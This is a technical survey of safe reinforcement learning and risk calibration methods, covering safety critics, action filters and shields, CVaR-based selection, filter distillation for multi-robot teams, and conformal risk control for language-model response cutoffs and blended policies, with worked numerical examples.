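In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) learn the score for a four-legged robot as a critic that predicts whether the robot will avoid failure over a fixed number of future steps. The filter linearises the critic around the proposed action, which gives a linear constraint whose g is the critic's gradient. The approximation gets worse as the correction grows, so it is sensible to score the corrected action again before executing it. With several constraints or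 limits on the motors, the filter generally has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

### Taking the tail from the critic

The critic in Recovery RL predicts a mean. A distributional critic lets the filter test a quantile or CVaR instead. For example, the critic could represent the future cost of each action by 20 equally weighted quantiles.

| Action | Predicted quantiles of cost | Mean | VaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 10% |
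|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 18 at 0, one at 50, one at 200 | 12.5 | 0 | 125 |
| Slow | 16 at 0, four at 40 | 8 | 40 | 40 |

The CVaR is the average of the two highest quantiles. A CVaR limit of 100 rejects the fast action and accepts the slow one, while a VaR limit of 20 does the opposite. The filter can also compare the predicted CVaR with the episode's remaining budget.

Ju and colleagues use CVaR in a different sense. They train several critics and average the most pessimistic predictions. If five critics estimate the chance of staying safe at 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%, the mean is 90% but the average of the lowest two is 78%. This accounts for disagreement between critics but not variation in outcomes. A filter could account for both by computing the CVaR of cost from each critic and then averaging the highest results.

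Some systems train a policy to reduce tail risk but filter its actions by other criteria. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) uses a distributional critic and a CVaR objective to train a policy that hedges stock-index and volatility positions. A projection filter then enforces hand-written rules on each trade, including limits on its size and on how fast positions may change. The filter records which rule forced each correction, which helps auditors. But it doesn't use the critic's CVaR, so a trade can satisfy every rule and still add to the tail risk. In synthetic markets, the combined system reduced tail losses while preserving typical performance.

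### A step limit is not an episode limit

A 1% risk per step becomes a 63% risk over 100 independent steps, so the filter would have to limit the risk at each step to 0.051% to keep the episode's risk at 5%. A critic that looks accurate can still be unable to distinguish a 0.05% risk from a 1% risk.

Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that does not require independence. They look for a set of safe states such that, from every state in it, the next state is also in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of staying in the set for K steps is then at least (1 − δ)^K. Requiring only that the next state be safe would not be enough. For example, a robot heading for a wall at full speed may be safe now and one step later, but by then have no room to brake.

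To find such a set, Lederer and colleagues use the expected future cost V of a backup policy. The set contains the states where V is at most v. Suppose that, from every state in the set, the next state x′ satisfies

(1/β) ln E[exp(β V(x′))] ≤ v − m

for some margin m. By Markov's inequality, the chance of leaving the set in one step is then at most exp(−βm). Reaching 0.051% takes βm of about 7.6. A larger β gives rare bad outcomes more weight, which makes the condition harder to meet. The calculation also requires a probability distribution over the possible dynamics of the system.

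A critic that predicts violations over the rest of the episode can avoid the problem if γ is 1 and the critic is exact for the filtered policy, because Q at the first step is then the risk of the whole episode. However, Thananjeyan and colleagues used values of γ between 0.5 and 0.85. In one navigation task, γ was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in n steps scores 0.8ⁿ, so it exceeds the threshold only when it is at most five steps away. In a maze with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the limit is two steps. These thresholds mostly determine how early the filter reacts, so they can't be read as accepted accident rates.

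### Why greedy choice by CVaR fails

CVaR widens the gap between per-step and whole-episode risk, because the best action for the tail of the remaining return may not be the best for the tail of the whole episode's return. Lim and Malik prove this in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* for the standard rule, which picks the action with the best CVaR of future return at each step.

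The following example uses their construction with specific numbers. A robot earns 1 for a delivery. When the corridor is clear, which happens 80% of the time, the delivery succeeds. If it isn't clear, the robot can try a detour, which earns 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, or give up and earn 0.05. The tail is the worst 10% of returns.

At the blocked corridor, the detour has a CVaR of 0 and giving up has a CVaR of 0.05, so the standard rule selects giving up. The resulting policy earns 0.05 in 20% of episodes, so its CVaR over whole episodes is also 0.05. A policy that always takes the detour earns 0 in only 4% of episodes. Its worst 10% consists of those 4% and another 6% with a return of 1, so its CVaR is 0.6. The standard rule therefore doesn't achieve the best static CVaR, even though a policy that ignores the past can.

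The standard rule does not optimise the nested version either. Suppose instead that the detour is compulsory when the corridor is blocked, but the robot can decline the job at the start and earn 0.05. The nested measure is 0 for the blocked corridor and therefore 0 for the whole job, so declining is better. Under the standard rule, the robot accepts the job because the CVaR of the total is 0.6.

Lim and Malik's repair keeps track of what the episode has earned so far. It rests on the earlier minimum formula for CVaR, which for returns Z becomes the maximum over s of s − E[(s − Z)⁺]/α. The agent does the following:

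1. At the start, choose the action with the best CVaR and set s to the α-quantile of its return.
2. After each reward r, replace s with (s − r)/γ.
3. Choose the next action with the smallest expected shortfall, E[(s − Z)⁺].

A distributional critic gives the shortfall as an average over its quantiles. In the example, a critic that has learned the detour policy sets s to 1. At the blocked corridor, the shortfall is 0.2 for the detour and 0.95 for giving up, so the robot takes the detour.

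Lim and Malik prove that this procedure carries out the optimal policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and if the critic has learned the policy's return distribution exactly. They leave open whether training produces such a critic. In the example, if the critic has instead learned the return distribution of the giving-up policy, s is 0.05. Giving up then has a shortfall of 0 and the detour has a shortfall of 0.01, so the robot gives up, which confirms the critic's prediction.

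In their experiments, the repair beat the standard rule at every tail share tested on a small problem with known solutions. On the Atari game Asterix, after 30 million training steps, the standard rule had a worse CVaR for the lowest 25% of returns than a policy trained on the mean alone.

Like the standard rule, a filter that rejects an action because the CVaR of its future cost is too high can force the robot to give up at the blocked corridor, even when the detour meets the limit for the whole episode. A filter that ignores past costs can also accept an action after the episode has used up its budget.

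### Errors in the critic

If the critic wrongly scores an unsafe action as safe, the filter lets it through. Violations are rare in the training data and become rarer as the policy improves, so the critic has the fewest examples of the actions the filter should block. Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples in a separate buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it, so that the critic continues to train on old failures.

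The table shows the share of violations that Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded as occurring when the recovery policy was already in control.

| Task | Recovery policy without a dynamics model | Recovery policy with a learned dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 95% | 98% |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot with a camera | 0% | not tested |

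In nearly all of the block task's violations, the critic detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. A better critic might not have helped much there, although some of the detections may have come too late. On the physical robot, the critic missed every violation, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

Searching for an acceptable action adds selection bias. Suppose every action in some state has a true risk of 5%, the limit is 1%, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each action has a 2.3% chance of passing, so a filter that resamples without limit accepts one after 44 draws on average, and that action still has a 5% risk. If the filter stops after ten draws, it accepts an action in only 21% of such states. Real critics make similar errors on similar actions, which weakens the effect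 but does not remove it.

A recovery policy that minimises the critic's risk estimate also favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two safety critics and use the higher estimate, which helps only where their errors differ. Leaving a margin below the risk limit also gives some protection but causes more interventions.

### When no action is acceptable

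If no action meets the constraint, a projection is undefined and resampling never ends. The developer has to decide in advance what the filter does in this case. Stopping is not always a safe default, since a walking robot may fall over and a drone cannot stop instantly in the air.

One option is to add slack, which lets the filter violate the constraint for a penalty. Ju and colleagues let the slack grow with the disagreement σ between their critics. The ‖g‖² in the projection formula becomes ‖g‖² + σ²/κ, where κ is the penalty weight on slack. In the wall example, with σ² = κ, the filter makes half the correction and the robot approaches the wall at 0.75 metres per second instead of 0.5. The filter therefore corrects less when the critics disagree more. Their pessimistic average over critics has the opposite effect, but relaxing a safety constraint because the critics disagree seems risky.

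Slack also limits what a guarantee covers. Tail-Safe had no hard-constraint violations when the solver found a solution without slack, but such a solution satisfies the constraints by definition. A developer would therefore also want to know how often the solver needed slack.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use one rule for both cases. They define h as the amount of harm in a state, with positive values unsafe, and train a critic Q to predict the highest h on the rest of the path if the robot does its best to avoid harm from the next step on. A neural network then learns to output an action a that minimises

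‖a − u⁰‖² + λ × (Q(s, a) + margin)⁺.

A large λ pushes the network toward the nearest acceptable action or, if there is none, toward the action with the least predicted harm. In the second case, an exact minimiser's Q is within D²/λ of the lowest possible Q, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For an acceleration between −1 and 1, λ = 100 makes this gap at most 0.04.

FAITH kept a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints entirely out of a protected area after a push in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 21.5% for an unfiltered policy and 84.5% for the best barrier filter. With FAITH, the robot learned to fall away from the area when it could not keep its balance, which lowered its return to 80, compared with 116 for that barrier filter. In episodes where every method failed, the robot entered the area 40% less deeply on average with FAITH than with the unfiltered policy, but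 only 7% less deeply than with the barrier filter that did best on this measure.

### Comparisons with penalties

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that penalise violations, two of them with a fixed or scheduled weight. All but the simplest used the same type of safety critic as Recovery RL, trained beforehand in the same way on recorded violations. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot, with three runs per method, its ratio was 3 times that of the next best.

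The ratio exaggerates small differences because the paper adds 1 to both counts before dividing. A method with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, while one with 100 successes and four violations scores about 20. The counts also cover violations during training rather than in a final test, so they are better evidence about safe learning than about the policy a developer would deploy. The five comparison methods included SQRL, which also has a filter. Recovery RL generally had few violations without losing successes, except on the moving-obstacle task, where it succeeded less often than the next best method.

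In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train the motion planner of a simulated robot that follows a person identified by a verbal description. Although the reward included a collision penalty, training raised the collision rate in scenes with similar-looking people from 11.0% to 13.8%. The trained robot kept following for longer, and some episodes that would have ended with it losing the person ended in a collision instead.

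TRACE then added a gate without changing the policy. A small network takes 84 inputs, including the person's apparent position and the planned movement, and predicts the risk of a collision. If the predicted risk reaches 0.868, the gate cuts forward speed to 25% and sideways speed to 60%, and leaves turning unchanged. Lyu and colleagues ran five trained policies on the same 1,380 episodes and compared the gate with slowdowns of a similar total size applied at other times.

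| Method | Success | Time spent following | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 44.0% | 55.4% | 13.8% |
| Constant slight slowdown | 43.4% | 55.1% | 13.7% |
| Slowdown at random steps | 44.0% | 55.5% | 13.7% |
| Gate with its score delayed by 37 steps | 43.7% | 55.6% | 14.0% |
| TRACE gate | 46.0% | 57.6% | 9.8% |

The gate acted on only 1.6% of steps, so its benefit comes from slowing down at the right moments. Changing the training was much less successful. Doubling the collision penalty raised the collision rate by 7 percentage points without improving success, and PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier during training, produced no usable policy. The PPO-Lagrangian failure is weak evidence against multipliers in general, since the run may only have needed better settings.

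With the gate, almost one episode in ten still ended in a collision. The gate used people's positions and identities from the simulator's sensors. With a learned person detector instead, the reduction in collisions shrank from about 4 points to about 1. When the instructions were ambiguous, a small initial improvement disappeared in a repeat evaluation. The gate can only slow a planned movement, so it cannot make the robot step aside for someone walking into it.

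### Training through the filter

A filtered policy can reach states that did not occur in training. It can also keep proposing an action that the filter cancels, so the robot stays safe but makes no progress. The usual remedy is to train the policy with the filter on.

When a filter replaces an action, the learning algorithm still needs a record of the one the policy proposed. For example, if the policy proposes driving into a shelf and the filter makes the robot brake, recording only the braking does not teach the policy what follows from its proposal. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. In an ablation without this relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the task.

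FAITH also trains its task policy through the filter, using only the task reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same policy without the filter in the loop, the return on a task where a simulated car drives around a circle fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. They also replaced the filter network with a search over 1,025 random actions, which was 18 times slower and kept only 96.9% of episodes safe. The search may be less safe because it looks for the nearest action that just passes the critic, which makes it more exposed to the critic's errors.

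Separating the filter from the task policy removes the penalty from the policy's objective, but the filter's training still uses the weight λ, which needs tuning. With the maximum λ set to a quarter of its chosen value, 95.3% of episodes were safe on the car task and 0.01% in a simple braking problem. Doubling the chosen maximum kept every episode safe on both tasks and reduced return only slightly, so a developer can err on the high side.

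Ju and colleagues instead add a term to the policy's training objective that penalises the distance between proposed and filtered actions, which should make large corrections rarer. They trained the policy on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with pushes and noisy actions. Their robot completed more episodes than one trained with PPO alone or with a learned barrier filter. A look-ahead of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to be too cautious.

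### Moving the filter into the policy

Some developers want to remove the filter after training because it is slow or needs information that the deployed robot lacks. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) study teams of robots that share a space. Their training filter needs every robot's position and proposed action. With 20 robots, it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy.

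Simply switching off the filter after training is dangerous. During training, the filter replaces many unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so the algorithm never observes their consequences and may overvalue them. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the policy isn't trained to recover from them.

Gadipudi and colleagues address the first problem with implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the actions the robots executed. In the distillation step, which addresses the second, they generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, use the filter to compute the correct action, and train the policy to imitate it. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision when policies trained with three robots ran without the filter.

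| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Distillation accounts for most of the improvement. Used alone, it was the safest method with 16 robots, but only 92.6% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method. The full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six training settings in which each robot saw only its surroundings. With a view of the whole scene and a simpler network, robots using it still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. In tests with small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights.

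### Which guarantees survive

FAITH's main theorem applies to a perfect filter, which always keeps the robot in states where safety remains possible and never changes an action that would keep it there anyway. With such a filter, the best policy for the task reward alone achieves the highest return of any safe policy. A learned filter is not perfect, and Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover the controller they deploy.

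The distilled policies keep more of their guarantee because it depends mainly on an error that the developer can measure. This error is the amount by which the robot's approach speed toward an obstacle exceeds the limit set by the filter's constraint. If the error always stays below αρ, where α is the barrier's rate and ρ is the safety margin in metres, the robot does not collide. With α = 2 per second and a margin of 10 cm, the policy may exceed the permitted approach speed by less than 20 cm per second. The errors do not build up over time because the permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer.

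For a policy that sometimes exceeds this, Gadipudi and colleagues bound the chance of a collision with a given obstacle at any one step by

M × E[e²]/(αρ)²

where the average runs over the distillation states and M is the largest factor by which the deployed policy visits any group of states more often than distillation sampled it. If M is 2 and the root-mean-square error is 1% of αρ, the bound is 0.02% per step. Over 500 steps it grows to 10%, so even a very accurate copy of the filter gives a fairly weak bound for an episode. The theorem also assumes that the robot controls its velocity directly. The drones flew policies that control acceleration, for which the evidence is empirical.

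Testing the complete system on held-out episodes, with the filter on or off as in deployment, requires none of these assumptions. In one walking task, for example, FAITH kept 99.95% of 4,096 episodes safe, so two were unsafe. If those episodes were not used to choose the policy, its true rate of unsafe episodes in that simulator is at most 0.15% with 95% confidence.

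## Filtering responses and blending with a safe policy

An action filter depends on the accuracy of its critic, and developers often set its threshold by hand. Two other methods choose a single number after training, using calibration data (held-out examples with known losses). One sets a cutoff on a machine-generated harm score and discards responses that score above it. The other limits how far a new policy may depart from a policy known to be safe. If the harm score is inaccurate or the new policy is unsafe, the system becomes less useful, but calibration still limits its risk. Both methods extend conformal risk control.

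### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) concerns systems with one adjustable setting, such as a cutoff for declining to answer. The technique requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss on any example. Given n calibration examples with losses between 0 and B, it picks the loosest setting for which

(sum of the n losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ d.

The expected loss on the next example is then at most d. The extra B stands in for the unknown loss on that example. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) explains the proof by comparing this choice with an ideal one that also uses the next example's loss. The ideal choice keeps the average loss over all n + 1 examples within d. Each of these examples is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected loss on the next example is also within d. The actual rule uses the worst-case value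 B for that example, so its setting is the same or stricter, which can't increase the loss.

This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. The earlier tests instead bounded the probability of accepting a policy that breaks the limit. The table compares the two guarantees for a 10% limit on the failure rate and 99 calibration examples. The comparison assumes that each example fails at every setting looser than some point, and that this point has a continuous distribution across examples.

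| Guarantee | Failures allowed | Average true failure rate | Draws with a true rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 9 | 10% | 46% |
| With high probability (δ = 5%) | 4 | 5% | 2.5% |

With 999 examples, the average rule still exceeds the limit in about half of all draws, but by less. The standard deviation of the true failure rate falls from 3 percentage points to 1.

Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose that in 5% of draws a procedure picks a setting that always fails, and in the other 95% it picks one that fails 10% of the time. The procedure satisfies the high-probability guarantee, but its average failure rate is 14.5%. An average guarantee makes sense for a company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems and cares about total harm. Someone who calibrates one system and relies on it for years would probably prefer the high-probability guarantee.

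### A cutoff for language-model responses

Chen and colleagues give a high-probability guarantee for CVaR and other tail measures. Their procedure for language models works as follows:

1. For each calibration prompt, sample several responses and drop those that are of poor quality or nearly identical to another.
2. Collect human ratings of how harmful the remaining responses are, and score the same responses with a model.
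3. For each possible cutoff, keep the responses with a machine score below it and record the worst human rating among them. If no response is left, record 0.
4. For each cutoff, compute an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts.
5. Start at the strictest cutoff and loosen it until the bound exceeds the limit. Use the last cutoff that passed.

For a new prompt, the system may return any candidate response that scores below the cutoff. If there is none, it declines to answer.

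Recording the worst rating makes the risk monotone in the cutoff. Suppose a prompt has five responses with machine scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and human ratings of 0.02, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.90.

| Cutoff | Responses kept | Mean human rating | Worst human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
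| 0.80 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The machine underrates the harm of the second response, so the mean rises and then falls as the cutoff loosens. The worst rating and its CVaR across prompts never fall, because loosening the cutoff only adds responses.

Monotonicity also lets the developer test any number of cutoffs without dividing δ among them. Let c* be the cutoff at which the true CVaR equals the limit. The procedure can pick a cutoff looser than c* only if the bound at c* is too low, which happens with probability δ.

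The chosen cutoff is guaranteed to keep CVaR within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ as the number of calibration prompts grows. This guarantee relies on the L-statistic approximation described earlier, and a DKW or Berk–Jones bound would extend it to any sample size. The theorem holds regardless of the language model or the accuracy of the machine scores, but it requires the recorded ratings to have a continuous distribution. The ratings don't strictly meet this condition because every abstention counts as exactly 0, though this probably matters little unless abstentions are common enough to reach into the tail.

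Abstentions also dilute the risk measure. If the system declines half of all prompts, the worst 10% of prompts correspond to the worst 20% of its answers. The CVaR of the worst 10% of answers could then be well above the limit even if the CVaR over all prompts is within it.

### Sampling cost and the toxicity experiment

The filter takes the least compute when responses are drawn one at a time and the first that scores below the cutoff is returned. As with resampled actions, this takes 1/p draws on average if a share p of the responses pass. The expected number of draws is the average of 1/p over prompts, so a few difficult prompts can account for most of the draws. Suppose 80% of responses pass for nine prompts in ten, and 5% pass for the tenth. The average is then 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.1 draws, and the difficult prompts account for almost two thirds of it.

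The system should apply the same quality checks as in calibration and stop after the same number of draws. Suppose only 1% of the responses to some prompt pass. With 40 draws, calibration finds no passing response 67% of the time and records a harm of 0. A system that kept drawing until it found one would always answer, so its risk could be higher than the risk estimated in calibration.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to produce toxic text. Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each prompt, of which at most 32 remained after the checks. They used scores from the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human ratings. For the machine scores, they retrained Detoxify on biased samples to produce three scorers, whose rank correlations with the original were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. They used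 60% of the prompts for calibration and the rest for testing.

The limits on CVaR ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the most toxic 20% of responses would have given a CVaR of about 0.14, and removing the most toxic 10% would have given about 0.36. The L-statistic version met the limits with the fewest draws per answer, because its tighter bounds allowed looser cutoffs. Sampling also took less computation when the scorer agreed more closely with the stand-in raters. This supports the idea that a bad scorer increases computing time rather than reducing safety.

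The experiment used no human ratings, which vary between raters and from day to day. The theory allows for this randomness, but the experiment didn't test it. Human ratings are also expensive, and 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 responses each could require 192,000 ratings. A developer can reduce this number by collecting ratings in order of machine score, since the procedure never uses ratings of responses above the cutoff at which it stops.

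### When a stricter setting is not always safer

One remedy for dilution is to limit the share of harmful responses among those the system gives, but this share can rise when the cutoff becomes stricter. For example, if one of ten responses is harmful, the share is 10%. If a stricter cutoff removes five harmless responses, the share rises to 20%.

*Conformal Risk Control* proves that if the loss is not monotone, the expected loss of its own rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the limit. This is due to the winner's curse, because the rule can select a setting that looks acceptable only by chance. Suppose the limit is a 10% failure rate and 100 settings each have a true failure rate of 15%, with independent results, while the strictest setting never fails. With 100 calibration examples, each of the 100 bad settings has a 5.5% chance of looking acceptable, so the rule picks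 a bad one more than 99% of the time. With 1,000 examples, it almost never does.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound the damage when there are m settings and the strictest has a true expected loss within the limit. The expected loss exceeds d by at most

B √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, this excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.8 with 10,000. Doubling the number of settings raises the excess with 1,000 examples only to 6.1. A developer can restore the original limit by subtracting the excess from d before applying the rule, if the strictest setting meets this lower limit. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, for this rule, the worst-case excess shrinks no faster than √(ln(m)/n).

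Angelopoulos takes another approach, based on stability, and shows that a rule's expected loss is close to the limit if adding or removing one example barely changes the loss. He applies this to classifiers that answer only when their confidence is above a cutoff. If one example moves the cutoff by at most K places in the ranking of confidences, the loss he analyses exceeds the limit by at most 2 × max(d, 1 − d) × E[K]/(n + 1), where d is the limit and n is the number of examples. With a limit of 10%, 999 examples and an average K of 5, this bound is 0.9 percentage points. Bounding the excess error rate among answered questions requires dividing by the share of questions answered, a step the paper's corollary omits. If the classifier answers half of the questions, the bound becomes 1.8 points.

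The generalised rule in *Conformal Policy Control* searches in the opposite direction. It starts at the strictest setting and stops before the first one that fails, so an isolated lucky result at a loose setting no longer affects the choice. The expected loss can still exceed the limit, by 50% in a case the paper constructs. The theorem therefore bounds the expected loss by the limit plus Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which any example's loss can change with the setting, and ε is how far the chosen setting moves, on average, when one calibration example is replaced.

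The first of the paper's three main experiments applied this rule to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The system removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. For limits from 0.5% to 10%, the new rule kept the average loss at or below the limit. Compared with Learn Then Test and a version of conformal risk control that first makes each loss monotone, it retained at least as many true claims and often many more.

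Learn Then Test was bound to be more cautious because it offers a high-probability guarantee. The share of false claims jumps whenever the system removes a claim, which makes K infinite, so the new rule's theorem doesn't cover this experiment. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, some of which a language model had written.

### Capping a new policy

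When the candidate is a policy, there may be no setting that changes the loss of an action. The main method in *Conformal Policy Control* therefore adjusts how often the policy takes each action. It blends the new policy with a safe one, whose expected loss is known to be within the limit. The blended policy is

π_β(a | x) = min(π_new(a | x), β × π_safe(a | x))/S

where x is the situation, a is the action, and S is the sum of the capped probabilities, so that the results add up to 1.

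Suppose the robot can take three routes. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the new policy with probabilities (0.10, 0.30, 0.60). With β = 2, the caps are (1.40, 0.50, 0.10), so the capped probabilities are (0.10, 0.30, 0.10). Their sum S is 0.5, and dividing by it gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). For the next table, we also assume that the robot damages its parcel on 1%, 4% and 40% of trips along the three routes.

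| β | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Trips with damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 or less (safe policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 50% | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| 12 or more (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25.3% |

With a damage limit of 10%, the best value of β is 1.8. The developer doesn't know the damage rates, so they estimate the risk from trips under the safe policy using importance weights. Starting from a very small β, the developer raises it for as long as

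(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ d

where wᵢ and Lᵢ are the weight and loss of trip i, and w_max is the largest weight that the next trip could have. As in conformal risk control, the calculation assumes the worst possible loss for the next trip. If the recorded losses match their expected values, 1,000 trips give a β of 1.7 and 100 trips give a β of 1.0.

The risk doesn't always rise with β. If the damage rates were 0%, 30% and 1%, the safe policy would damage 7.6% of parcels, the blend at β = 1 would damage 18.9%, and the new policy would damage 9.6%. The search would stop soon after moving away from the safe policy and never reach the new one, even though the new policy meets the 10% limit and could have passed a direct test.

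### What the policy theorem covers

The main theorem states that

expected loss ≤ d + max(d, B − d) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration example is replaced. If the loss is 0 or 1, the limit is 10% and β changes by 5% on average, the bound is 14.5%. The developer doesn't know ε in advance. They can estimate it by replacing examples and recalibrating, but the estimate isn't itself a guarantee.

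Unlike the rule for adjustable losses, the theorem needs no assumption about how quickly the loss changes. Multiplying β by some factor changes the probability of any action by at most that factor. In the example, doubling β from 1 to 2 multiplies the probability of the third route by 1.6.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, the calibration data come from several policies, each trained partly on the results of earlier ones. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over all possible orders of the data, which is infeasible. The practical algorithm treats all past policies as one mixture and uses the largest weight in a sample as w_max, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. In the first round, all the calibration data come from the safe policy, so the mixture is unnecessary, and the cap ensures that no weight exceeds β/S.

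The guarantee also holds only on average over situations. A policy could meet a 10% limit by harming 91% of a group that makes up a tenth of all users and 1% of everyone else. The method treats each action as a single decision in a situation drawn from a fixed distribution. To apply it to an episode of many steps, the developer would have to treat the whole sequence of actions as one action, and the importance weights would again multiply over the steps.

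Finally, the method limits a mean, whereas Chen and colleagues limit a tail. A developer can partly control the tail by using the fixed-threshold formula for CVaR. To limit the CVaR of the worst 10% to 100, they could set t = 50 and use the excess cost above 50 as the loss, with a limit of 0.10 × (100 − 50) = 5. Without the stability term, CVaR would then be at most 100 on average over calibration draws. But the formula divides the stability term by the tail share, so if the maximum cost is 200, an ε of 5% adds 145 × 0.05/0.10 = 72.5 to the bound on CVaR. Even without this term, a large share of calibration draws could give a CVaR above 100.

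### Experiments with blended policies

In the second main experiment, which used three tabular datasets, a model chose ten further records to learn from, preferring those it was most uncertain about. These were also the records most likely to break an artificial feasibility rule. With a violation limit of 20%, blending kept violations under control while the model's test error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without blending.

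In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Preference training improved the model over 20 rounds. Without blending, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Blending kept this share near the chosen limit, and some limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. An infeasible sequence is harmless here, so the experiment provides little evidence about limits of 1% or less. At such limits, the worst-case loss added for the next example has a much larger effect.

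An appendix compares the method with a standard optimiser that learns a model of the constraint while it searches. The task was to maximise a two-dimensional function with at most 40% of proposals falling in infeasible regions. The optimiser alone exceeded this limit at all three sampling temperatures. Blending its proposals with a safe but suboptimal distribution kept the violation rate well below 40%, with similar or higher reward.

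The optimiser has no input for a desired violation rate, so the paper compares blending with tuning a temperature by hand. It doesn't test blending against training with a multiplier, which accepts a limit directly.

### Compared with training under a penalty

The two methods and penalty-based training need different things from the developer.

| | Response cutoff | Blended policy | Penalty-based training |
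|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Human ratings of sampled responses | A safe policy and its recorded losses | A cost estimate during training |
| To change the limit | Recalibrate the cutoff | Recalibrate β | Usually retrain |
| Work per answer or action | Repeated draws, each scored | Repeated draws, with probabilities from both policies | One draw |
| Guarantee | CVaR within the limit with probability 1 − δ, for large samples | Mean loss within the limit plus a stability term, on average | Usually none for the final policy |

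Calibration is most useful when the limit may change. For example, a hospital and a games company could use the same language model with different cutoffs. Chen and colleagues suggest going further by converting each machine score into the lowest limit at which the response would pass, but they leave the theory for future work. As with Learn Then Test, a developer who wants to compare several limits before choosing one has to account for the comparison in advance.

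A response cutoff can satisfy any positive risk limit by abstaining more often, but blending starts from the safe policy, so it needs a limit at least as high as that policy's risk. In the route example, the safe policy damages 3.7% of parcels, so blending could not guarantee a limit of 3%. If nobody knows the safe policy's risk, the developer has to test that policy first.

The main drawback of both methods is repeated sampling. The system can draw from the blend by proposing an action from the new policy and accepting it with probability min(1, β × π_safe/π_new). This takes 1/S draws on average, or two when β = 2 in the example. Proposing from the safe policy takes β/S draws, or four in the example, so it needs fewer draws only when β is below 1. At β = 1, S equals the overlap between the two policies. If they overlap by only 1%, each accepted action takes 100 draws on average, and each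 draw requires calculating the action's probability under both policies. Language models that produce long responses can easily overlap this little.

A penalty requires computation once, during training, and adds almost none to each use, so it suits a system that gives billions of answers under a stable limit. It also combines well with both methods. If training has made harmful responses rare, more responses pass the cutoff, and a new policy trained to stay close to the safe one overlaps with it more, which reduces the number of draws.
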